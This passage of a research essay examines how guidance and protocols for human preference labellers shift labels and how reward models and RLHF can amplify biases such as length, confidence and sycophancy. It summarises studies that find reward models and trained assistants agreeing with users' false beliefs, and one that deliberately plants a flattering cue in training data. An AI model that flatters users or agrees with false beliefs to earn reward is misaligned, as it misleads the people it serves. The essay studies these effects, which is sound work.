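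People almost never asked for help, even with this encouragement. Conrad and Schober transcribed 35 pairs of interviews. In the conversational ones, respondents asked for clarification on only 6 of 165 questions, and interviewers volunteered it on another 137. If labellers behave similarly, a chat room that offers help only on request will leave most misunderstandings uncorrected, while a facilitator who volunteers explanations will influence far more labels. The interviewers' explanations were accurate for 116 of 121 questions, but only five interviewers gave them, each with about two hours of training.

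These were factual questions. In *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) extended the design to opinions, which are closer to preference labels. They randomly assigned 490 people to one of the two styles in a telephone survey and repeated ten questions at the end.

| Type of question | Answers changed, standardised | Answers changed, conversational |
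|---|---|---|
| Factual | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Opinion | 19.7% | 27.8% |
| Opinion, interviewer could define the answer scale | 23% | 40% |
| Opinion, interviewer could define the subject | 17% | 20% (not significant) |

Most of the effect on opinions came from defining the scale. For a question about driving while tired, interviewers could explain that "extremely risky" meant causing an accident every time and "not at all risky" meant never causing one. Someone who thinks tired driving is very dangerous might well choose a lower rating after hearing this, without changing their mind about the danger. The pattern remained when the researchers left this question out. Similarly, a facilitator who defines "much better" could change how strongly labellers say they prefer a response. This would affect the reward model if the lab gives strong preferences more weight in training, as Nvidia did.

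Hubbard and colleagues attribute the extra changes to better understanding. This is reasonable for purchases, where Conrad and Schober could compare what people listed with a definition. It is a bigger assumption for opinions, because nobody could independently check whether the new answers were closer to what people thought. The experiment does show that a live explanation can change a recorded opinion, which is the main concern for preference labels.

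### Discussion without a facilitator

Labellers who discuss a case can also influence one another. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had online workers judge whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. They formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. Members discussed the case by text chat under pseudonyms, with no facilitator, and then each privately chose a final answer. They could also call the case "irresolvable".

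To test whether the discussion itself mattered, the researchers randomly assigned some workers to reconsider their answers alone and others to reconsider after seeing their group's votes. On 25 sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed the cases were more accurate than those in either comparison group (p < 0.001 and p < 0.05). Seeing the votes without discussion made no detectable difference. This suggests that workers changed their answers because of the arguments, not merely because they were outnumbered.

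The comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, however, while the discussion condition had 316. The researchers also left "irresolvable" answers out of the accuracy scores, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. *Cicero* (2019) supports the main finding on a similar task. Live argument between workers raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while earlier systems that showed people general justifications raised it by 6.8.

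Schaekermann and colleagues also checked for groupthink. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split, about half ended up agreeing on the majority's answer. The researchers conclude that their method discouraged people from blindly following the majority. But the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups that the dissenter won over, so the majority's answer could still have prevailed in most of the groups that reached agreement. The workers also had a financial reason to agree, since the researchers offered 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the correct answer.

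Cases were easier to settle when some members wrote much more than others. This could mean that a well-informed person explained the answer, or that a persistent one pressured the others into agreeing. Groups were less likely to settle a case when members attributed the disagreement to personal taste or a vague definition. Many comparisons of AI responses involve both, so discussion may resolve fewer of them. When it does resolve one, there is no known answer to check whether the group improved the label or just stopped disagreeing.

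### Facilitated groups that judge AI behaviour

The study most similar to facilitated preference labelling is Google DeepMind's *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 44 people from four groups in the United States (women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians) to judge short conversations with a chatbot. Participants first rated how appropriate each conversation was on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then joined one of eight 90-minute video discussions, where a professional moderator asked them to explain their ratings and respond to one another. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again without the other participants seeing their answers.

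The article doesn't compare these two sets of ratings, which could show whether people changed their minds or came to agree more. Bergman and colleagues instead used the discussions to write 38 rules for chatbots. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that five years of work in the software industry meant the user no longer counted as underprivileged. A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and suggested someone who could. A rating of 2 out of 7 would have recorded the participant's disapproval but not the answer they preferred. *STELA* is therefore good evidence that facilitated discussion helps people explain their views, but it doesn't show whether discussion changes those views.

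Even a published comparison would have needed a control group, because people's judgements also change with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts who labelled attempts at social influence listed an average of 2.28 consequences before the main work and 3.27 after it. The average for non-experts barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. If the *STELA* ratings changed, some of the change could come from looking at the same conversation twice.

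Some evidence suggests that discussion brings people's judgements closer together. In *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), 28 Montréal residents rated and ranked images of streets, partly in small groups. Structured discussion increased agreement on some criteria, although disagreements remained. The same thesis describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations that produced 37,710 comparisons of images. Mushkani trained an image generator directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model. In a later workshop, residents favoured the trained version in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The project had no matching set of comparisons collected without the community process, so the effect of that process on the model is unknown.

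*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI models as facilitators for groups of three deciding how to divide money between charities. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants clearly preferred having one (p < 0.001). *Training language models to follow instructions* surveyed 19 of OpenAI's labellers and found that they also appreciated the researchers' communication. Labs may have good reasons to provide help that people like, but its popularity is weak evidence of whether it changes the labels.

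### How facilitators reduce the information in a dataset

Facilitators may differ in, for example, how strict they are about factual errors or how tolerant they are of long answers. Labels collected under the same facilitator then tend to err in the same direction, so they contain less information than the same number of independent labels.

Suppose each facilitator oversees m labels, and any two of those labels have a correlation of ρ. If the variance of a single label is s², the variance of their average is

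s²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the labels are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is s²/m. The part in square brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

If 10,000 labels are split evenly among ten facilitators, the number of labels per facilitator, m, is 1,000. If the correlation between labels from the same facilitator, ρ, is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, and the dataset contains about as much information as 910 independent labels.

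| Labels | Facilitators | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10.99 | 910 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100.99 | 990 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.99 | 5,025 |

If labellers split about evenly between two kinds of response, even a correlation of 0.01 means that the share choosing one kind typically varies by about five percentage points from one facilitator to another (√(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05). The average over ten facilitators is then typically off by about 1.6 points, however many labels each one oversees. Collecting ten times as many labels with the same facilitators would therefore barely reduce this error, but spreading the original 10,000 over more facilitators would reduce it a lot.

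The value of 0.01 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have published an estimate for people who facilitate preference labelling. The true value could also vary within a dataset. A facilitator with firm views on medical advice might influence every label on that topic and none on poetry.

Survey researchers have measured this correlation for interviewers. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested whether interviewers who explain questions in their own words each push answers in a different direction. In a national face-to-face survey, conversational interviewing improved the answers without often or substantially raising the correlation. Labs could learn from the design of a related analysis by West, Conrad and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned people to interviewers,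 and interviewers to one of the two styles, then checked the answers against official records. Differences between interviewers came more from the answers people gave than from which people took part.

### Why a shared script can hide a bias

A lab might try to lower ρ by giving all its facilitators the same script. This makes them more consistent, but any bias in the script then affects every group equally. The design effect doesn't reflect that shared bias because it measures only differences between facilitators.

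In the screw example, 70% of labellers prefer the short answer. Suppose ten facilitators work without a script, and the share in their groups varies by about five points around 70%. The correlation is about 0.01, so the design effect is above 1 and the labels hold less information than the same number of independent labels would, but the average is still about right. Suppose instead that all ten read out a script that praises thoroughness, and the share falls to 41% in every group. The correlation is then zero and the design effect is 1, as they would be for 10,000 independent labels, even though the script has reversed the majority preference.

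Checking whether labellers agree wouldn't reveal the problem either. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labellers and compared their rankings. This can identify a careless labeller, but not a script that misleads all of them.

West and colleagues could detect a bias shared by all their interviewers because they had official records of the right answers. Most preferences have no such record, so a lab would need to compare its labels with labels from people who never heard the script, ideally a control group with equal contact time.

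## Do shifted labels produce systematic reward model biases?

Praise for thoroughness in a script can push every group of labellers towards choosing a long list. For users to see a difference, the shift must correlate with a feature of the responses, such as length, across many prompts. The reward model must then learn to score that feature higher, and optimisation must make the assistant produce more of it.

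No published study seems to have followed one piece of guidance from people's labels on AI responses to a biased reward model. There is evidence for each step, though, and mathematically a shift of a few percentage points can grow into a large change in behaviour. Reward models have well-documented biases, which researchers have traced to the preference data and to the base model (the language model that a developer turns into a reward model), but they haven't separated the effect of guidance from everything else that shapes the data.

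### How a three-point shift can grow

Suppose labellers split evenly between short answers and long lists. The lab then rewrites its instructions, and a fifth of the labels come from people who have read the new version. If the new wording makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the list, the overall share choosing it rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, to 53%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same figures to illustrate the effect of stress on labellers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference rises from 0 to

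ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12

This is tiny beside the difference of 0.85 in the screw example. What happens next depends on the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting model. Developers usually measure the distance between the two by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the penalty has weight λ, the theoretical optimum of training is

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / λ)

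An extra 0.12 of reward therefore multiplies the odds of the list by e^(0.12/λ). With a weight of λ = 0.1, that is e^1.2, or about 3.3. An assistant that used to give the list and the short answer equally often now gives the list 77% of the time.

| Penalty weight λ | Odds of the list multiplied by | Share of lists, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
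| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With a weight of 1, the assistant reproduces the labellers' split. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raises their odds to the tenth power, so a small majority among labellers becomes a much larger one in the assistant's responses.

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the 53% exactly, that the lab doesn't rescale the rewards, and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. Real training is approximate, so the change could be smaller. The calculation also covers only two responses. The assistant will write more lists in general only if lists gain the same advantage across a class of prompts. If the new instructions raise the reward for lists on some prompts and lower it on others, the effects may largely cancel.

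Best-of-n can amplify a reward bias much less. Suppose lists and short answers are equally common, and the rewards for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but lists score 0.12 higher on average. The highest-scoring of 64 responses is then a list about 57% of the time, because the selection depends mostly on differences in quality.

### When optimisation enlarges a bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases it exactly when, among the starting model's possible responses to such a belief, those that agree have a higher average value of e^(reward/λ) than those that correct it. Under light optimisation, this condition simplifies to agreeing responses having the higher average reward.

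Under heavy optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with a weight of 2 on the penalty for departing from that model reduces agreement to 45%, but a weight of 0.5 raises it to 85%. A lab that tested only a weight of 2 would conclude that training reduces agreement, and would miss the increase under heavier optimisation.

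The starting model must also produce both kinds of response. If it never agrees with the false belief, training can't amplify that agreement. In the list example, a model that starts with 5% lists reaches only 15% when the odds multiply by 3.3, a rise of 10 points instead of 27.

In this theory, only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap favours agreement whenever the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response are positive across those comparisons. The reward can therefore favour correction even when most labellers prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose 55% of labellers choose the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% choose it in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the reward favours correction. Guidance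 that leads nearly all labellers to reject a few bad responses could thus outweigh a mild preference in the other direction across the remaining pairs.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-n selection to responses from another model. Agreement rose with n on those prompts and fell on the rest.

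This is good evidence that a reward gap predicts which way optimisation moves an assistant. It doesn't show where the gap came from, because the researchers did not examine the labels behind these reward models. The gap favoured correction on most prompts, so the reward models were not consistently sycophantic.

### An experiment that trained models on each group's labels

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test of how a change in annotation protocol affects models trained separately on the resulting labels. The models were classifiers that detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets, not reward models, and the experiment changed the layout of the task but not the written guidance.

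The researchers recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples. Every layout used the same 3,000 tweets. Within each layout, three people judged each tweet, and each person judged up to 50. The table shows how often annotators applied each label.

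| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%. Even if labels from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 6.7-point gap would be about four times its standard error.

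The smaller differences are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference in hate speech between the two layouts with two screens per tweet. A simple comparison that treats every label as independent gives only about 2, and allowing for correlation between labels would normally lower it further. But people applied the hate speech label more often when that question came first, whether they answered tweet by tweet or in two passes. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found the same pattern: people applied the label 46.6% of the time when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

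Kern and colleagues can't say why the single screen produced the fewest labels. People may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Seeing the two categories together may also have made them think harder about the distinction. In the layouts with two passes, people may have been tired or bored by the time they reached the second.

For each layout, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels for 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on tweets with the relevant label and its accuracy on tweets without it. The models scored between 77.2% and 80.2% for offensive language and between 68.1% and 70.4% for hate speech when measured against the pooled test labels from all five layouts.

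The models' predictions also differed. On offensive language, models from the four layouts with separate screens agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The single-screen model agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. Single-screen annotators had applied the offensive language label least often, so the layout's effect on the labels probably carried over to the model. On hate speech, agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 and no layout clearly stood out.

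Some of this disagreement would arise between any two groups of annotators. Comparing two groups that used the same layout would have shown how much. The ten training runs measure only the effect of random seeds.

Models did not do best on test labels from the layout they were trained on. If a layout had given its annotators a distinctive idea of which tweets were hateful, a model trained on their labels should have predicted their other labels best. By contrast, when Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons from an AI model, the reward model trained on each format tended to do better when evaluated in that format.

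A plausible explanation is that the layouts mainly changed how readily people applied a label, and had less effect on which tweets they thought were worst. One of the two performance measures that Kern and colleagues used, the area under the ROC curve, depends only on how a model ranks the tweets, so a general change in how strictly people labeled wouldn't affect it.

The clearest effect in this experiment was a change in how often people applied each label. That change might not affect a Bradley–Terry reward model, because general strictness cancels out in comparisons. The delivery-game experiments did fit a reward to each group's labels, but the rewards often changed without a matching change in the labels. Neither study shows how much guidance biases a reward model for text.

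### Which biases do reward models have?

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for four biases that appear throughout recent research. They are preferences for longer or shorter responses regardless of quality, for particular formatting, for confident language even when the answer may be wrong, and for agreement with the user.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for most of these. To test for length bias, they wrote a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The short correct answers averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. An older model preferred the long correct answers. Several newer models preferred the short ones, and sometimes even preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference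 for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also preferred confident answers. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, the models preferred the one that didn't express doubt.

Fein and colleagues tested for agreement with the user by keeping only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the models favored that answer 24% to 63% of the time. These tests mostly used questions with a correct answer, so the biases may be larger or smaller on open-ended requests.

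Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote responses to increase one of five features at a time: length, lists, technical jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models and a panel of people then compared the versions. On average across the features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

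The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response used a list or similar structure, it was preferred in 65.5% of pairs. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model that attributed the whole preference for structure to formatting would add 0.64 to the reward, about five times the 0.12 in the earlier calculation. But structured answers may also have been more complete or better organised, so formatting may explain only part of the preference.

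Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can exaggerate small patterns in their data. Some of the apparent exaggeration comes from the way the study counts preferences, because a reward model always gives the same response the same score, while people's choices vary. Suppose that in every pair, 65.5% of people would choose the structured response. A perfectly fitted reward model would prefer it in 100% of pairs, but a majority of three people would choose it in only about 73%. The reward models in the study preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time, and structure was the feature on which they came closest to people's choices.

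For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs. Differences in counting can't explain this, but a difference in protocol might explain part of it. For every feature except vagueness, the panel had instructions to "pay close attention to the content and formatting" and to justify each choice in detail. The training data came from several datasets collected in other ways. The same people might have been more impressed by jargon if they had judged quickly and without giving reasons, but the experiment doesn't test this.

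### Do the biases come from guidance?

Preference data can teach a reward model to favor a superficial feature. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a flattering phrase to the training data as a strong but unreliable clue to the better response. The standard Bradley–Terry reward model was vulnerable to this bias, especially when more of the data was contaminated. This supports the claim that patterns in the labels can bias a reward model, but the pattern was planted deliberately, so the result doesn't show that guided feedback collection would produce one.

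Changing the training data can also greatly change a bias, even with the same base model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, using a test of whether style distracts a model from substance. On the hardest part of the test, the earlier model scored 49.3 and the later one 86.5. The later model learned from 26 million selected pairs instead of about 80,000, and the labelling methods were also new, so we can't attribute the improvement to the instructions.

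Other evidence points to the base model as a source of bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data. The Gemma model's top answers were variations of "Love", and the Llama model's were variations of "Freedom".

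Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models before reward model training. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable. Guidance can't explain it, because both base models learned from the same labels.

The base model also seems to affect how often a reward model agrees with users. Three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested came from the same Skywork training process but had different base models. They accepted a user's wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The 43% came from a much smaller model, so size may explain part of the range.

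*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, concludes that another kind of bias comes mainly from preference training. The researchers kept a response the same, changed the short text in front of it, and checked which version the model preferred. The base models began with different patterns of preferences, but these became similar after training on preference data. The two findings are compatible, since training may overwrite some of a base model's biases and leave others in place.

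Even a bias that comes from the data may not come from guidance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses appear more often among the preferred ones in preference datasets. Labellers may prefer length itself, or their instructions may have favoured thoroughness. The stronger models in a dataset may also have written longer answers, so labellers who chose purely on quality would produce the same pattern. Separating these explanations requires varying the guidance while keeping the same response pairs, the same base model and comparable labellers, and none of these studies did that.

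The same paper argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another, because superficial features tend to occur together. A correction for length is most likely to increase sycophancy and confidence. The argument is about corrections to the reward model, but a similar problem could arise if a lab told labellers to ignore length. They might rely more on a confident tone, and a test for length bias alone would not detect this.

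Shapira and colleagues suggest one way the collection protocol itself could cause sycophancy. In some projects, the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses. If that person holds a mistaken belief, a response that agrees with the prompt also agrees with the labeller. The researchers predict less sycophancy when someone else judges the responses, because that person is less likely to share the mistaken belief, but they have not tested this. A lab could test it by randomly assigning each pair of responses to the prompt's writer or to another labeller.

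### What structured labelling improved

*Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest to testing guidance with human preference labels and modern reward models. The same annotators labelled pairs under three protocols. The simplest showed them only the conversation and two responses. The second added a task description, the qualities a good answer should have and a guideline for judging that pair. The full protocol also gave them search engines and AI assistants, and required them to check facts and have an AI model run code.

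| Labelling method | Average benchmark score | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With attributes and guidelines | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Guidelines alone added only 0.7 points to the simplest method. The researchers used a different set of pairs for each method so that annotators couldn't remember their earlier answers. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from guidelines could be mostly due to differences between the sets.

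The full protocol produced a further, more convincing gain of 2.1 points, but it combined stricter rules with new sources of information. Someone who finds the correct legal deadline through a search may change a label because of that fact rather than any instruction about what to value. AI assistants could also have influenced judgements directly, as suggested answers did in the experiments on interviews. Because the same people used all three methods, what they learned from one could have affected their work with another.

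The experiment covered only the first of eight rounds of data collection, and it measured average performance on benchmarks. A higher average doesn't show whether guidance biased the reward model towards length, confidence or anything else. The results are still a good reason to give labellers time and tools to check answers.

### Could stress shift labels too?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could have a similar effect to biased instructions. They hypothesise that labellers under prolonged stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If many labellers work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together.

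The paper contains no new label data, and the 3-point shift in its example is only an illustration. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. There is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses.

The hypothesis makes testable predictions. Labellers' preference for unconditional support should grow as they see more distressing content. Assistants trained on their labels should show the effect most on prompts about grief, abuse or loneliness, and hardly at all on ordinary factual questions. The proposed pilot study would look for this pattern in public language models at different stages of training. It could show that the pattern exists, but not that stressed labellers caused it.

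Stress among labellers could also make the effect of guidance hard to measure. Suppose a lab rewrites its instructions in the fourth week, just as labellers begin a batch of distressing conversations. If their labels then shift towards warmer responses, researchers can't tell from a before-and-after comparison whether the new instructions or the stress caused the shift.

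## When is a guided label a distortion, and when is it a better measurement?

In the screw example, a script that praised thoroughness cut the share of labellers who preferred the short answer from 70% to 41%. Whether the script made the labels worse depends partly on what the labellers thought before hearing it. They may have had a preference that the script overrode, or one they expressed badly until the script helped them. They may also have had no settled preference, in which case both percentages depend on how the lab asked.

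Psychologists have good evidence that people often settle on a preference only when someone asks for it, although most of that evidence comes from studies of gambles and political questions. In AI feedback, whether guidance distorts a label or makes it a better measurement depends on the task. A lab can often show that guidance improved the labels when labellers were applying a policy or checking a fact. On matters of taste, the lab usually can't tell whether guidance improved the labels without going back to the labellers.

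### Do people have a preference before anyone asks?

In the 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire best describes how people make important, complex or unfamiliar choices.

Much of the evidence comes from cases where people reverse their preference when the question changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets gain 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of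 those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic argues that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose.

Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals by raising the stakes and letting people say they had no preference. The reversals persisted until researchers used markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent, but we can't infer from this which of their original answers was right.

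In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests people who have to choose tend to pick the option that is better on the most important quality, because this is easy to justify. Preference labels are also choices, so labellers may give more weight to the quality their instructions put first than they would if they considered the trade-offs carefully.

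Labellers, however, can read both responses, so their task is more concrete than pricing a gamble. Bansal and colleagues compared ratings with direct choices between AI responses and found that ordinary disagreement could explain most of the apparent reversals. It would be wrong to assume that most preference labels are as unstable as the casino prices.

If people do construct a preference while answering, no earlier preference exists for guidance to corrupt, but guidance can still be good or bad. Slovic and two colleagues argued that people who design surveys about environmental values should work as "architects" who help build a defensible answer, not as "archaeologists" who uncover one. Slovic also describes the philosopher MacLean's argument that doctors help form a patient's preferences when they explain the options, and that they should do this consciously and without dominating the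 patient. A facilitator who explains a labelling task is in a similar position.

### Answers from people without an opinion

Some people answer a question even though they have no opinion about it. The political scientist Philip Converse studied this with interviews in which the same Americans answered political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reports that answers two years apart had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5, and that answers four years apart were typically just as closely correlated. If people had gradually been changing their minds, answers four years apart should have differed more. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real position and picked an answer more or less at random, perhaps to please the interviewer or avoid seeming ignorant.

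Smith also cites a 1978 experiment in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Only 4.7% said "don't know" when the question didn't mention that option, compared with 22.4% when it did.

Other researchers blamed the questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen estimated that vague questions and answer categories caused nearly all the inconsistency. Even a person with a firm opinion may interpret a vague question differently on another day. Smith doubts that people divide neatly into those with opinions and those without, and suggests a continuum.

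Preference labels raise the same problem. According to adambrown.info's notes on *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse's 1964 essay, only about 65% of people stayed on the same side of an issue from one interview to the next. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar rate, 68%, for repeated comparisons of AI responses. Labelers could produce that 68% by having fixed preferences but making errors 20% of the time, or by guessing on 64% of comparisons and never changing their answer on the rest (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). The lab needs more labels or a clearer task in the first case, and a way to record a tie in the second.

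Asking a third time wouldn't settle which explanation is right. There are only two possible answers, so if any two sessions agree 68% of the time, all three agree 52% of the time under either explanation. A fourth session would help, because the answers would split two against two in 24% of comparisons if people were guessing, but in only 15% if they were making errors. A clue that is easier to collect is how strongly people say they prefer a response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, choices marked "slightly better" were less stable, so the researchers tested models only on those marked "much better".

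### Four kinds of answer in AI feedback

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to AI feedback. They sort answers into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. They recommend excluding it or giving it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but the lab should improve the question.
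- A measurement artifact comes from a problem such as misreading the task. The lab should fix the task or screen the labellers.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, even if it isn't fully settled. The lab can train on it.

They searched PRISM, the collection of conversations that Broukhim and colleagues also used, for cases where one person gave different scores to the same response to the same prompt. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.

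The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common each type is in preference data, because the researchers examined only inconsistent answers. They also classified the cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic remarks as non-attitudes.

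Some scores may have changed because people saw different alternatives. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how people in PRISM first scored responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the numbers hidden. In later turns they scored two responses from the same model, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Someone might reasonably give the same plain greeting 50 next to a livelier one and 100 next to a broken one.

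Some identical responses may have appeared together in a single turn. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a user's thanks that mentions tips on investing money, and the same model is unlikely to have written exactly that in two separate conversations. If the two copies appeared side by side, their scores show how people rate duplicates, not whether their opinions change over time.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether people judge equivalent requests alike. They used PluriHarms, a dataset for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar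 request in different words.

This is better evidence that wording affects judgements, but one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one of the pairs is debatable. The first prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asks for "detailed steps" and doesn't rule out exploiting them. Someone could reasonably consider the second more harmful.

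### Does removing inconsistent people correct the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgement too permissive.

The result depends on how they measured inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

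inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so widely spread scores may show that a person is telling them apart. Suppose two people rate five prompts about weapons, from mildest to worst, and each would give the same scores again tomorrow. Each person's randomly picked scores have a variance of 1,000.

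| Person | Scores | Average | Variance | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 94 | 64 | 0.06 |
| Discriminating | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 800 | 0.80 |

The formula makes the second person look almost random, even though that person distinguishes between the prompts more finely. Removing that person raises the average score from 77 to 94 without correcting any mistakes.

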